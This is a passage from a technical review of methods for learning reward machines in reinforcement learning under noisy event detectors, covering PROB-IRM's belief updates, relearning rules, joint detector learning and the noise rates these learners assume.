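Law and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need to know the noise level in advance. It doesn't take a maximum number of errors as input, as some learners do, but its penalties still imply a noise rate, as the Bayesian derivation showed. In most of their tasks every example had the same penalty, and in the graph and journey tests the errors were random and didn't depend on the examples' content. These are close to the conditions under which a uniform penalty is right.

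Law and colleagues tested a different kind of noise from that in noisy traces. They changed an example's label and left its context intact, which corresponds to an outcome error, whereas PROB-IRM's errors are in the context. The video data come closest to a trace, but each example includes the true state at one moment and requires a prediction about the next, whereas a reward machine learner never sees the machine's state.

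In one respect, event errors may be easier to outvote than swapped labels. Swapped labels all support the same wrong answer, whereas missed events spread their support over many. When Law and colleagues swapped more than 50% of the labels in another set of tests, ILASP3 often learned the opposite of the target, such as "greater than or equal to" instead of "less than". In the earlier example of a five-event task, where the detector misses a fifth of the events, complete traces make up 33% of goal traces, and each of the five versions with a single missing event makes up 8%. The correct trace has four times as many copies as any of them, so the duplicate count gives it four times the penalty.

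Later work with noisy examples has mostly dealt with other kinds of data. Parac and colleagues cite uses of ILASP and related systems in materials discovery and weather forecasting, and describe PROB-IRM as the first method to learn reward machines directly from a noisy labelling function and use them. Their survey of noisy logic programming covers only the ILASP family, so other logic-program learners may have handled noisy traces or temporal formulas.

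PROB-IRM also keeps ILASP's basic score, which treats each trace as either covered or not, and adjusts only the rule lengths and penalties. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) mentions a newer system that lets users define their own scoring function. A score designed for detector noise could penalize a machine for each detection error needed to explain a trace.

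## How does an agent use and revise its reward machine when any trace may be wrong?

ILASP returns a machine that explains most of the traces collected so far. The agent then trains a policy with that machine and must decide when to replace it. Both tasks are simple if the labels are right, because the agent always knows its machine state and one trace that ends in the wrong state proves the machine is wrong.

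### Relearning at the first counterexample

ISA and JIRP learn a new machine as soon as a trace contradicts the current one, but with a noisy detector, the trace may be wrong. Suppose the agent already has the true machine for the Coffee task, and detection errors make 5% of episodes contradict it. The first false counterexample arrives after 20 episodes on average, and the agent has only a 0.6% chance of completing 100 episodes without one.

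Whenever PROB-IRM learns a new reward machine, it also discards the old policy and trains another from scratch. Parać and colleagues saw performance drop suddenly each time this happened. An agent that relearned its machine after every contradiction would rarely have more than a few dozen episodes to improve its policy before starting over.

A noisy trace doesn't have a definite end state to compare with the outcome. PROB-IRM therefore keeps a machine-state belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the machine may be in. It uses this belief to choose actions, calculate rewards and decide when to relearn the machine.

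### The machine-state belief

Let b(u) be the probability that the machine is in state u, and let P(σ) be the probability that σ is the true label at the current step. PROB-IRM gets P(σ) by multiplying the probabilities of the separate propositions. The updated belief is

b′(u) = Σ b(v) · P(σ),

where the sum runs over every pair of a state v and a label σ for which the machine moves from v to u.

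Parac and colleagues work through the start of the Coffee run with 99% accurate coffee and office sensors and a perfect decoration sensor. The belief starts entirely on u₀. On the starting square, neither the coffee nor the office sensor fires, so the probability of coffee is 0.0002. The agent then moves left and the coffee sensor fires, so the probability of coffee there is 0.6513.

| Belief after | u₀ (no coffee) | u₁ (has coffee) | Accepting | Rejecting |
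|---|---|---|---|---|
| the starting square | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |
| the coffee square | 0.3486 | 0.6513 | 0.0001 | 0 |

In the second row, the machine is still in u₀ if it was there before and the coffee report was false, which has probability 0.9998 × 0.3487 = 0.3486. It is in u₁ if the agent has just picked up coffee (0.6511) or already had some (0.0002).

The 2026 version of PROB-IRM feeds the four numbers and the agent's observation to a neural network that chooses the action. The 2024 version stored its estimates in a table, so it cut each belief to a fixed number of decimals and treated nearby beliefs as the same.

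The update treats every reading as independent evidence, so three firings on one coffee square raise the belief in u₁ from 0.65 to 0.96, although the agent has learned nothing new about the square. Silent readings also add up. If the agent stands on an empty square for all 500 steps of an episode and the coffee sensor never fires, the belief in u₁ still climbs to about 9%. If the sensor's errors were independent, 500 silent readings should have reduced that belief to almost zero.

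### Rewards calculated from the belief

In the 2026 version, a completed task is worth 1, a dead end −1 and anything else 0. Since the agent isn't sure which machine state it is in, PROB-IRM pays the expected reward. Parac and colleagues prove that this is the rise in belief in the accepting state minus the rise in belief in the rejecting state:

reward = [b′(accepting) − b(accepting)] − [b′(rejecting) − b(rejecting)].

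Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final belief in the accepting state minus the final belief in the rejecting state. The agent is therefore rewarded for believing that it has succeeded, whether or not it has.

Suppose the coffee report in the example was false, and the agent walks on to the office, where the sensor fires. The probability of being at the office is 0.48, so the belief in the accepting state rises to 0.65 × 0.48 = 0.31, and the agent receives a reward of 0.31. The episode continues, which proves that the task isn't done, but the update uses only the labels, so the belief stays at 0.31. If the agent stays and the sensor fires twice more, the belief rises to 0.48 and then 0.56. PROB-IRM ends an episode once the accepting and rejecting states together hold at least half of the belief, so the episode ends there, with a total reward of 0.56 for a failed delivery.

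If the reward machine is known to be right, the agent can move its belief out of the accepting state whenever an episode continues. While the machine is still in doubt, this correction would erase useful evidence, because a strong belief in success during an unfinished episode also counts against the machine.

PROB-IRM uses reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way. The potential Φ(u) of a machine state u is the number of machine states minus the length of the shortest path from u to the accepting state. The potential of a belief is the average of Φ weighted by the belief. The extra reward at each step is γ times the new potential minus the old one, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future reward. Rewards of this form don't change which policies are optimal.

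Shaping with the handcrafted Coffee machine gives the agent no bonus for fetching coffee. The machine has an edge from u₀ straight to the accepting state, for a square that has both coffee and the office, so u₀ and u₁ are both one step from the end and have potential 3. Without that edge, u₀ would have potential 2. With γ = 0.9, moving from certainty in u₀ to a belief of 0.65 in u₁ would then give a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2.65 − 2 ≈ 0.39, compared with −0.2 for standing still. A learned machine probably lacks the edge, because no square on the map has both coffee and the office.

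Parać and colleagues found in 2024 that shaping shortened training considerably and helped more as noise increased. They attribute part of this to relearning: shaping encourages the agent to follow a wrong machine closely, so it soon produces traces that expose the mistake. In the 2026 experiments on Coffee, shaping still sped up training, but the benefit hardly varied with noise. Parać and colleagues suggest that the new version depends less on shaping because it collects more traces before learning its first machine.

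### Three ways to act on noisy labels

Li and colleagues study how to act when the reward machine is known and correct but the labels are unreliable. They first show that this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. The full state consists of the environment state and the machine state.

The quality of the detector doesn't change the best achievable behaviour, because the detector computes its scores from a history of observations and actions that the agent already has. A good detector only makes that behaviour easier to learn. If the agent can see the whole environment state, it can in principle do just as well without seeing the true labels, because it could work them out from the history.

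The second result fails when part of the environment is hidden. In Li and colleagues' counterexample, the world stays in one of two states for a whole episode, and the agent earns 1 at each step if it picks the action that matches the state. The agent can't tell the states apart from its observations, but one proposition is true in only one of them. An agent that sees the true labels knows the right action after one step, while an agent without them can only guess.

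They compare three strategies:

- **Naive:** turn each score into true or false with a cut-off, and follow a single path through the machine.
- **Independent belief updating:** update a machine-state belief by the formula above. PROB-IRM does this.
- **Temporal dependency modelling:** predict the machine state directly from the whole history, usually with a trained neural network.

A strategy is consistent if some detector exists with which it always produces the exact probability of each machine state given the history. All three strategies are consistent when the agent sees the full state, but only the third is consistent in general. The naive strategy can't represent a 50-50 belief. Independent updating can, but it can't undo that belief when later evidence contradicts it. Suppose the machine leaves its start state when A holds and can never return. The first observation leaves a 50% chance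 that A holds, and the second shows that A never held. By then, independent updating has already moved half of its belief out of the start state, and no later label can move it back.

Consistency is a weak guarantee because a strategy can meet it by relying on a perfect detector. The Gold Mining environment is fully observable, so all three strategies are consistent there, but two of them fail with the robot's imperfect map.

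| Strategy | Gold Mining | Traffic Light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | digs once in a pyrite cell and leaves | reverses through red lights | cleans the kitchen |
| Independent belief updating | digs in the same cell repeatedly | waits for green | stays outside the kitchen |
| Temporal dependency modelling | digs in several cells | waits for green | cleans the kitchen |

In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and returns home, where it receives a delayed penalty if it ran a red light. Its camera faces forward, so it can't see the light while reversing through the intersection. The light is usually less than 50% likely to be red, so the naive strategy always records "not red", and the agent learns to reverse through. An agent that keeps a belief instead retains some probability of a violation, so it learns to face the light and wait.

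In Kitchen, each chore has a 1/3 probability of being done at the start. The naive strategy rounds this down to "not done", which is often wrong but sends the agent into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing. Independent updating counts the 1/3 as a new chance at every step, as with the repeated digs. After ten steps outside the kitchen, it puts the probability that any given chore is done at 98% and the probability that all three are done at 95%, while the true probability for all three is 1/27.

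Li and colleagues trained these policies on the true rewards and used the belief only as an input to the policy, but the wrong belief still kept the agent out of the kitchen. PROB-IRM also calculates its rewards from the belief, so its agents get less correction when the belief is wrong.

An agent can learn a good policy even when its belief about the machine state is sometimes wrong. In Colour Matching, a robot car must touch the pillar whose colour an instruction names, avoid the others and then enter a portal. All three strategies produced good policies, although only the neural network tracked the machine state accurately on test episodes from a random policy. The other two were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and a trained agent could remove the doubt by driving closer.

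Temporal dependency modelling learned about as quickly as an agent with the true labels in all four environments and reached a similar final reward. In Gold Mining it was independent updating modified to count only the first dig in each cell, and in the other three it was a neural network. An agent with a memory of its past but no information about the machine made little progress in any environment. Li and colleagues warn that temporal dependency modelling, their best method, needs a separate predictor for each task, and that some machine transitions may occur too rarely to train one. PROB-IRM has no true machine states to train such a predictor on, so it uses independent updating despite its errors.

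### When to learn a new machine

PROB-IRM relearns when the machine predicts outcomes badly over many episodes. At the end of an episode, the belief gives a probability to each outcome: goal for the accepting state, dead-end for the rejecting state and incomplete for all the others. The agent knows the real outcome, and the episode's error is

error = −ln(probability that the belief gave to the real outcome).

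The error is the cross-entropy between the machine's prediction and the outcome. An unfinished episode with 0.9999 of the belief outside the two final states has an error of almost 0. A successful delivery that the machine gave a probability of 0.65 has an error of 0.43. PROB-IRM averages the errors since the last relearning and calls ILASP when the average exceeds a threshold β. The published β is 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.55 for the real outcome.

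Training starts with a machine that never leaves its initial state, so it gives every success and every dead end a probability of 0. Unless the program caps the logarithm, an episode that ends in either has infinite error, and one such episode is enough to justify the first learning run.

(In 2024 Parać and colleagues described the rule the other way round, with relearning when the average falls below β. A low cross-entropy means that the machine fits, so this was presumably a slip, and the 2026 paper has the opposite.)

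Even the true machine has a positive error, because noise leaves the agent unsure which state the machine is in. Suppose the agent completes the task on every episode, and each sensor fires once when it should. If k of the required events have noisy sensors with sensor confidence q, the belief in the accepting state is about q^k, and the average error is −k · ln q.

| Sensor confidence | 1 noisy event | 2 noisy events | 3 noisy events | 4 noisy events |
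|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.77 |

With β = 0.6, even a perfect agent with the true machine would trigger relearning if three or more events were noisy at a confidence of 0.8, or if just one were noisy at 0.5. The 2024 experiments included a confidence of 0.5, and relearning became more frequent with more noise. In the 2026 experiments the frequency was stable, which Parac and colleagues attribute to collecting more traces between checks. Their main experiments also went no lower than 0.8 and usually made only one sensor noisy, which keeps the true machine's error at about 0.22.

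PROB-IRM also limits needless changes in two other ways. After each relearning, it waits for a warm-up period of a minimum number of episodes before relearning again. It adopts a new machine only if that machine's ILASP score is better than the current one's.

The score check only rejects a new machine that ties with the current one. ILASP returns a machine with the best possible score, and the current machine is among its candidates, so the new machine can't score worse on the same examples. PROB-IRM therefore switches whenever the new machine scores better, however small the improvement. The threshold β determines how often PROB-IRM looks for a better machine.

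Parac and colleagues varied β from 0, which triggers relearning at every opportunity, to 2, which allows the typical probability of the real outcome to fall to 13.5%. They used CoffeeMail, in which the agent collects coffee and mail in either order and takes them to the office, because PROB-IRM relearns several times on this task. Performance changed little with β, which they attribute to the score check. That is plausible, but they kept the check on at every value of β, so the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the warm-up period. The pseudocode also omits the check and resets the policy after every ILASP run, so it is unclear whether the agent still loses its policy when the check rejects a machine.

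### Why a good policy produces poor data

An agent that has learned to solve a task follows nearly the same route every time. Its traces then contain few of the dead ends, unfinished attempts and alternative solutions that the learner needs to work out the machine's intermediate states and other paths.

With finite penalties, a rare trace loses influence as common ones accumulate. ISA avoids this problem because it must fit every trace it has stored, however old or rare. Suppose a CoffeeMail agent has 50 deliveries in which it fetched coffee first and 50 in which it fetched mail first, and it always fetches coffee first from then on. If all three outcomes are present, the goal examples share a third of the 3,200 penalty budget, about 1,067. The mail-first traces begin with half of that, about 533. A machine needs at least two more edges and three more conditions to accept them, which adds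 7 to its length when an edge counts 2 and a condition 1. After about 7,500 more coffee-first deliveries, the mail-first traces weigh less than 7, and removing that branch would improve ILASP's objective, even though the branch is correct and even if every label was correct.

PROB-IRM counters this by generating examples from the machine it is using:

1. List every path from the initial state to the accepting or rejecting state, as a sequence of edge conditions.
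2. Take every subsequence of each path.
3. Turn each condition into the smallest label that satisfies it, and record the outcome that the machine gives to the resulting trace.

The Coffee path "coffee, then office" gives ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ as a goal trace, and ⟨{coffee}⟩ and ⟨{office}⟩ as incomplete traces. A successful agent no longer produces the incomplete ones. A path with n edges has 2^n − 1 non-empty subsequences, so the number of examples grows quickly with the length of the task.

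Parac and colleagues tested the method in WaterWorld, where the agent is a ball that floats among twelve moving balls of six colours. In the RGBC task, it must touch a red, a green, a blue and a cyan ball in that order. At a sensor confidence of 0.8, agents that used the generated examples, each weighted a quarter as much as a real one, converged much faster than agents without them.

The generated examples come from the machine, not the environment, so they also preserve its mistakes. In the pseudocode, PROB-IRM adds them after every episode, so evidence for a wrong machine keeps accumulating. The reduced weight limits this effect, and a quarter was the smallest of the four non-zero weights in the hyperparameter search. The RGBC experiment compares only training with and without the examples, so it doesn't show how much the effect slows the correction of a wrong machine.

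### Can relearning go on forever?

ISA provably reaches a correct machine after finitely many steps when the labels are right. It keeps every counterexample and requires each later machine to fit them all, so it never returns to a machine it has rejected. There are only finitely many machines up to a given size, so the search must end.

With finite penalties, an agent can return to a machine it has rejected. Parac and colleagues show this with a noiseless task in which the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B. Each edge adds 6 to a machine's score, and the penalties of all examples add up to 10. The correct machine has two edges and scores 12. A machine with one edge, which accepts only A or only B, scores 6 plus the penalties of the traces it misses. In the worst case, the agent always visits whichever place the current machine doesn't reward.

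| Traces reaching A | Traces reaching B | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Score, A only | Score, B only | Machine in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | none | 6 | 16 | A only |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 11 | A only (tie) |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 9 | B only |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 12 | A only |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 10 | B only |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 12 | A only |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 10 | B only |

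The correct machine never wins, and the learner switches between the two wrong ones without end.

The example is missing a fourth candidate, the machine with no edges. It misses every trace and always scores 10, so it beats both one-edge machines in the second row and ties with the better one in the last four. An edge cost of 5 fixes this. The better one-edge machine then scores at most 9 whenever the penalties differ, while the correct machine and the empty one both score 10, and the cycle continues as in the table.

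With infinite penalties, PROB-IRM would have to fit every example. ISA's proof would then apply again, but contradictory traces would leave no solution, as they do in ISA.

Parac and colleagues consider endless cycling unlikely in practice. One reason is that, after the first few switches, the number of traces needed for another switch grows exponentially, even if the agent is trying to contradict its machine. By the hundredth machine, the agent has recorded about 2.8 billion traces, 500 million of them for the latest switch. The growth comes from rounding ILASP's penalties to whole numbers. Shares of 5.4 and 4.6 both become 5, and the agent keeps its current machine when the penalties tie. One kind of trace must outnumber the other by at least 11 to 9 before the penalties become 6 and 4. With exact shares, a lead of one trace would be enough, and the agent could force a switch every two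 episodes.

Their other reason, which doesn't depend on rounding, is that a trained policy follows a narrow set of routes, so the proportions of different traces settle and the scores stop changing. The choice of machine is then stable but not necessarily correct. In the example, an agent that settles on going to A keeps the A-only machine indefinitely, because its traces give the learner no reason to add B.

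## Can the event detector and the reward machine be learned together?

PROB-IRM keeps revising its reward machine during training but never updates its event detector, so its labels are as unreliable in the last episode as in the first. An agent that passes the same coffee machine hundreds of times could use those visits to learn where the coffee is. Once its labels were correct, it would no longer need a reward machine learner that tolerates labelling errors.

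### Working out where the events are

Verginis and colleagues add this idea to JIRP. For every square and every proposition, their agent stores the probability that the proposition is true there. Its sensor model gives the sensitivity s and the false-alarm rate f (1 minus the specificity). By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the odds that the proposition is true by s/f when the sensor fires and by (1−s)/(1−f) when it doesn't.

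Suppose s = 0.8, f = 0.3 and the agent starts at 50%. Each firing multiplies the odds by 2.67, and each reading without one multiplies them by 0.29. Ten readings of a coffee square typically include eight firings, which brings the probability to 99.5%. Ten readings of an empty square typically include three, which brings it to 0.3%. The agent then counts a proposition as true wherever its probability is at least 50% and passes the resulting traces to JIRP's SAT-based search.

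Verginis and colleagues found it too difficult to prove that these probabilities converge to the truth, so they plotted them for 500 random sensor models in each of four cases. The argument is short in logarithms. If the proposition is true, a reading changes the log-odds on average by

s · ln(s/f) + (1−s) · ln((1−s)/(1−f)),

which is positive unless s = f. The probability therefore tends to 1, provided that the sensor model is correct and the readings are independent. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.3, it takes about nine readings to move from even odds to 100 to 1. With s = 0.5 and f = 0.4, it takes about 226.

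The agent keeps two copies of its probabilities. The running copy changes with every reading, while the working copy, which supplies the labels, stays fixed. After each episode, the agent sums the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two copies over all squares and propositions. If the sum reaches a threshold, the agent replaces the working copy with the running one and discards its reward machine, policy and stored traces.

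The agent discards the traces because their old labels may contradict the new ones. In the earlier false-office example, the old traces would still contain an unrewarded office visit after coffee. The agent could instead have preserved the evidence by storing the squares it visited and relabelling them.

While the labels are wrong, there may be no reward machine consistent with the traces, as in the false office example. Verginis and colleagues therefore limit the number of states, and the agent keeps its last valid machine if the search exceeds the limit.

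### What the guarantee and the experiments cover

Verginis and colleagues prove that their agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy under two conditions. The thresholded labels must become exactly right after finitely many episodes, and each episode must last at least 2^(m+1) · (n+1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of squares and n the number of machine states. The first condition removes the noise by assumption, and the rest of the proof follows JIRP's. For OfficeWorld's 108 squares and a four-state machine, the second condition requires about 3 × 10³³ steps per episode. The experiments used 2,000 steps per episode, so the theorem doesn't explain their success.

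The largest experiment used 75 house floor plans, with five runs on each. The agent had to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen. Two of the sensor models came from a neural network trained on 3,000 other floor plans, and two had random firing probabilities.

| Sensor model | Steps until half the runs succeeded | Average restarts | Floor plans where the agent found a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
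| network, sampled every episode | 44,400 | 1.6 | 75 of 75 |
| network, sampled once | 48,900 | 2.8 | 75 of 75 |
| random, 0.1 to 0.9 | 40,100 | 3.7 | 75 of 75 |
| random, 0.4 to 0.5 | 45,700 | 6.6 | 75 of 75 |
| random labels, never updated | 189,900 | none | 63 of 75 |

The last row leaves out the 12 floor plans where the search for a machine took too long, so it overstates how well the agent that didn't update its labels performed. In a harder task on seven floor plans, that agent never found a machine.

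Sensor quality makes little difference in the first four rows because the simulator draws every reading from the same sensor model that the agent uses, so the agent always knows exactly how unreliable its sensors are. This is also true of the rows with a neural network. The network only sets the firing probabilities, so its mistakes about rooms never mislead the agent. In OfficeWorld, a sensor that was always wrong did as well as a perfect one because the agent knew it was always wrong and reversed its readings. With each sensor, half the runs succeeded after 776,000 steps. Verginis and colleagues leave sensor models that don't match the readings to future work.

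Ordinary Q-learning and a deep Q-network failed in OfficeWorld, but they received random labels that never improved. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have failed with the updated labels.

The method needs many readings of the same square. In the algorithm as written, the agent receives a reading for every square at every step. If its sensors covered only the square it was on, with s = 0.5 and f = 0.4, the agent would need about 24,000 steps to settle whether one proposition holds in each square of OfficeWorld, even if it spread its visits evenly. With camera images, the agent may never see the same view twice. For continuous spaces, Verginis and colleagues suggest grouping the positions where the same propositions are true, but the agent would need the true labels to form those groups.

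The propositions must also stay where they are. PROB-IRM handles each reading separately, so it also works in WaterWorld, where the coloured balls move.

### Training the detector from reward

A detector that generalises across images has to learn what coffee looks like. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) train a neural network to do this without labelled images. The agent is given the reward machine for its task but has to learn to recognise the events in it.

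The network takes an observation and gives a probability to each symbol, where exactly one symbol is true at a time and "nothing here" is one of them. The reward machine becomes a set of matrices. Each symbol i has a matrix Mᵢ, whose entry in row u and column v is 1 if the symbol moves the machine from u to v. If pᵢ is the probability of symbol i, PROB-IRM's update of the machine-state belief q becomes

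q′ = Σ pᵢ · (q Mᵢ).

Another matrix turns q′ into a probability for each possible reward. Every step is differentiable, so the error in the predicted reward can be propagated back through the machine to adjust the network's weights.

For example, suppose the reward machine for the Coffee task gives a reward of 0 in u₀, 0.5 in u₁ and 1 in the accepting state. Given an image of the coffee square, an untrained network assigns a probability of 1/3 each to coffee, office and nothing. The belief in u₁ is therefore 1/3, and so is the predicted probability of a reward of 0.5. The observed reward is 0.5, so the loss is −ln(1/3) = 1.10. Training raises the probability of coffee for that image, and at 0.9 the loss is 0.11.

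This works because the reward changes when the agent picks up the coffee. Umili and colleagues found that the detector learns poorly when rewards come only at the end of a task. In their example, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order. A success shows only that the last item was one of the three. They therefore assume a shaped reward that depends on the distance to the goal, which sorts the machine's eight states into four reward levels. Something in the environment has to recognise each item to give that reward. A simulator can do this easily, but a customer who confirms a delivery doesn't report when the robot picked up the coffee.

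The experiments used small grid worlds with five symbols, where the agent saw either its coordinates or a 64 by 64 pixel image. Over five runs per task, agents with a neural reward machine earned almost as much reward as agents with the true detector, especially when they saw coordinates. Agents with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn its own memory, did much worse. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses a neural reward machine to train a detector for agents that follow temporal-logic instructions, again without labels for the observations.

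### Learning both parts

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) also makes the machine's matrices trainable. The method needs no prior knowledge of the task except the number of symbols, and the designer chooses the number of machine states. A softmax keeps each row of the matrices a probability distribution, and a temperature setting pushes each row towards giving one transition a probability of 1.

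They tested the method on eight tasks in the same two kinds of environment, with five symbols and five runs per task. It generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, and the gap was largest when the task included items to avoid. They suggest this is because the immediate penalty for touching such an item gives the learner a clear signal.

Dewidar and Umili got almost the same results with 5 machine states as with 30, although two of the eight tasks need more than 5. Visiting three items in any order takes eight states, one for each set of items already visited. A deterministic machine with five states can't represent that task, but the learned model can spread probability over the five states and store extra information in those probabilities. High reward therefore doesn't show that the model learned the right machine. Dewidar and Umili report only rewards and don't compare the learned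 machines or detectors with the true ones.

In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) learn reward machines without using propositions. Their learner treats each move (a square, an action and the next square) as a possible trigger for a change of machine state. It looks for identical moves that earned different rewards and uses integer programming to find the fewest machine states that explain the differences.

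On four OfficeWorld tasks, the agent learned to act optimally, but the total solving time rose quickly with the difficulty of the task.

| Task | Traces stored | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| coffee to office | 4 | 0.1 s |
| mail to office | 8 | 0.6 s |
| coffee and mail to office | 39 | 4,200 s |
| visit A, B, C and D in order | 44 | 12,000 s |

Intermediate rewards helped here too. On a cooking task, the learner took about 4 seconds when each stage had its own reward and about 1,100 seconds when the agent received the total at the end. On a larger task, it took about 154 seconds with intermediate rewards and didn't finish within 100,000 seconds without them.

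In the coffee-and-mail task, the learned machine had 3.2 states on average, although the full task needs four. In some runs, the agent settled on one order for collecting the coffee and mail and never learned the other. Hyde and Santos's method also requires exact rewards and discrete states. Its triggers are tied to particular squares, so a machine learned on one map would not work on a map where the coffee is elsewhere.

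Two papers from 2026 also avoid a handmade labelling function. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, put formulas over the raw observation on the machine's transitions and report the same results as existing reward machine methods. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* infers a reward machine from an agent's states and policy without rewards, and queries for longer versions of particular trajectories when the data are insufficient. Its tests are also on grid worlds.

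### Two errors that cancel out

If the event detector and the reward machine are learned together, a wrong detector and a wrong machine can together predict every reward correctly. Suppose the detector outputs "office" at the coffee machine and "coffee" at the office. Combined with a reward machine that gives a reward for "office" followed by "coffee", it predicts the same rewards as the true detector and the true reward machine.

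| What the agent does | True labels | True machine pays | Swapped labels | Swapped machine pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetches coffee, goes to the office | coffee, office | 1 | office, coffee | 1 |
| goes to the office only | office | 0 | coffee | 0 |
| goes to the office, then the coffee machine | office, coffee | 0 | coffee, office | 0 |

More episodes cannot distinguish the two pairs of detector and machine, because they differ only in the names of their propositions. OfficeWorld's eight propositions can be renamed in 8! = 40,320 ways. A detector can also report coffee on every square except the coffee square and still fit the data, if the machine's conditions use "not coffee" in place of "coffee". Verginis and colleagues' agent avoids this inversion because its sensor model specifies whether a detection is evidence for or against coffee.

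A renaming does not hurt an agent that only has to do this one task, because its rewards and best policy stay the same. The error matters when a person reads the machine, writes a new one over the same propositions, or uses the detector for another task.

A detector can also merge events that the task treats alike. In an example from Verginis and colleagues, the agent must bring coffee or water to the office, and its detector reports the water as coffee. The machine for "coffee, then office" therefore fits every reward on that map. The error would matter in a later task that required water.

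Other errors survive only because the agent hasn't explored enough. If a trained agent always passes the mail square on its way from the coffee to the office, a detector that reports "coffee" at the mail square fits all the agent's successful episodes. An episode in which the agent fetches and delivers only the mail will reveal the mistake.

Even a perfect detector leaves some of the machine undetermined. Xu and colleagues note that several machines can encode the same reward function if they differ only on label sequences that the environment never produces. For example, the Coffee machine has a direct edge for coffee and office together, which OfficeWorld never triggers.

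### What breaks the tie

Knowing the reward machine rules out most of the renamings. If the reward machine for the Coffee task is fixed, the swapped detector would predict a reward for visiting the office and then the coffee machine, and one episode that did this without reward would contradict it. The swap can't be ruled out in a task that requires two items in any order, because the reward machine treats the items identically.

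Umili and colleagues call such a renaming a reasoning shortcut, and they count the ones that remain consistent with every possible episode. Their count includes the correct naming and allows several symbols to share a name, so five symbols have 5⁵ = 3,125 possible renamings. These are the counts for the eight tasks that Dewidar and Umili list, worked out from each task's structure.

| Task | Renamings that fit every episode |
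|---|---|
| a and b in any order | 54 |
| a, b and c in any order | 24 |
| a, then b | 27 |
| a, then b; c at any time | 4 |
| a and b in any order; avoid c | 8 |
| a and b in any order; avoid c and d | 8 |
| a, then b; avoid c | 4 |
| a, then b; avoid c and d | 4 |

In the first row, a and b can swap names, which gives two options, and each of the other three symbols can take any of the three irrelevant names, which gives 27. The counts average 27.25 for the first four tasks and 6 for the last four, matching the 27.3 and 6 that Umili and colleagues found with their search algorithm. Many of these renamings only mix up symbols that the task ignores.

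A second task that uses the same detector can help for the same reason. Adding "a, then b" to "a and b in any order" rules out swapping a and b, which reduces the number of renamings from 54 to 27. The remaining ones involve symbols that neither task uses.

Labelled examples are a more direct solution, since one labelled observation of the coffee machine is enough to choose between the true and the swapped detector. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) first trains its detector on labelled trajectories, and a person can then write any reward machine over the same propositions.

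Pretrained models can instead supply the meanings of the propositions. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model writes both the propositions and the machine from a task description, and a vision-language model decides which propositions are true in each image. Both models already link the word "coffee" to coffee, so swapping its meaning with another proposition's is no longer as good an explanation as the correct assignment. The detector still makes mistakes, which the method's reward mechanism is designed to tolerate. Because the machine comes from the description rather than from traces, errors in the description can change it but detection errors can't.

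## Where does the noise rate come from, and how is the error tolerance set?

Verginis and colleagues' agent can correct its labels only because it is given its sensors' error rates in advance. Every noise-tolerant learner relies on some figure of this kind, such as an error rate for each sensor, a cap on misclassified traces, or a total penalty. The figure can come from an assumption, labelled data, the traces themselves, or tuning.

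### Who supplies the number

| Learner | Figure it uses | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ISA, JIRP | zero errors in events and outcomes | assumption |
| Verginis and colleagues' agent | each sensor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate | assumption; the simulator uses the same values |
| PROB-IRM, main experiments | each sensor's sensitivity and specificity | assumption |
| PROB-IRM with linear classifiers | a score for each proposition | labelled data from 1,000 random episodes |
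| Li and colleagues' trained detectors | a score for each proposition | 2,000 labelled episodes per environment |
| Gaglione and colleagues' MaxSAT learner | error budget κ | the user |
| PROB-IRM's tolerance for unexplained traces | penalty budget of 3,200 | tuning |

None of these learners estimates a noise rate from its traces. PROB-IRM uses sensor figures to determine which grounded traces it samples. These figures were assumed in the main experiments and came from labelled data in a smaller one. A separate setting, the penalty budget, determines how many of the sampled traces the machine may leave unexplained.

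Estimating sensor confidence takes a lot of labelled data. A coffee sensor with a sensor confidence of 0.8 gives a false alarm on one in 213 readings from squares without coffee. A designer who labels 2,130 such readings should expect ten false alarms, give or take three. Seven false alarms would give an estimate of 0.85, and thirteen would give 0.75.

The share of traces that conflict with the true machine depends on the length of the task as well as the sensor error rate. If detectors miss 10% of events, 19% of goal traces conflict with the true machine in a two-event task, and 41% in a five-event task. Even a designer who knows the exact sensor error rate therefore can't calculate this share, because the learner is still trying to find the task's length. One way around this is to learn a machine, simulate the sensor errors on traces from that machine, and check whether the share of conflicts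 matches the share that the learner left unexplained.

### Why the fewest disagreements point to the true machine

The classical theory deals with outcome errors. Angluin and Laird (*Learning From Noisy Examples*, 1988) assume that examples arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that each example's class, here goal or incomplete, flips with the same probability η < 1/2. They prove that a learner can then choose the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest recorded examples.

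For reward machines, let d be the share of traces on which a machine M gives the wrong outcome. M disagrees with the record if M is wrong and the record is right, which happens with probability d(1 − η), or if M is right and the record is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − d)η. The total is

disagreement rate = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true machine has d = 0, so it disagrees with the records at rate η, and every other machine disagrees at least as often. At 10% noise, the true machine disagrees with 10% of the records, and a machine that is wrong on 5% of traces disagrees with 14%. Noise narrows the gap between them from 5 percentage points to 4 but doesn't change their order.

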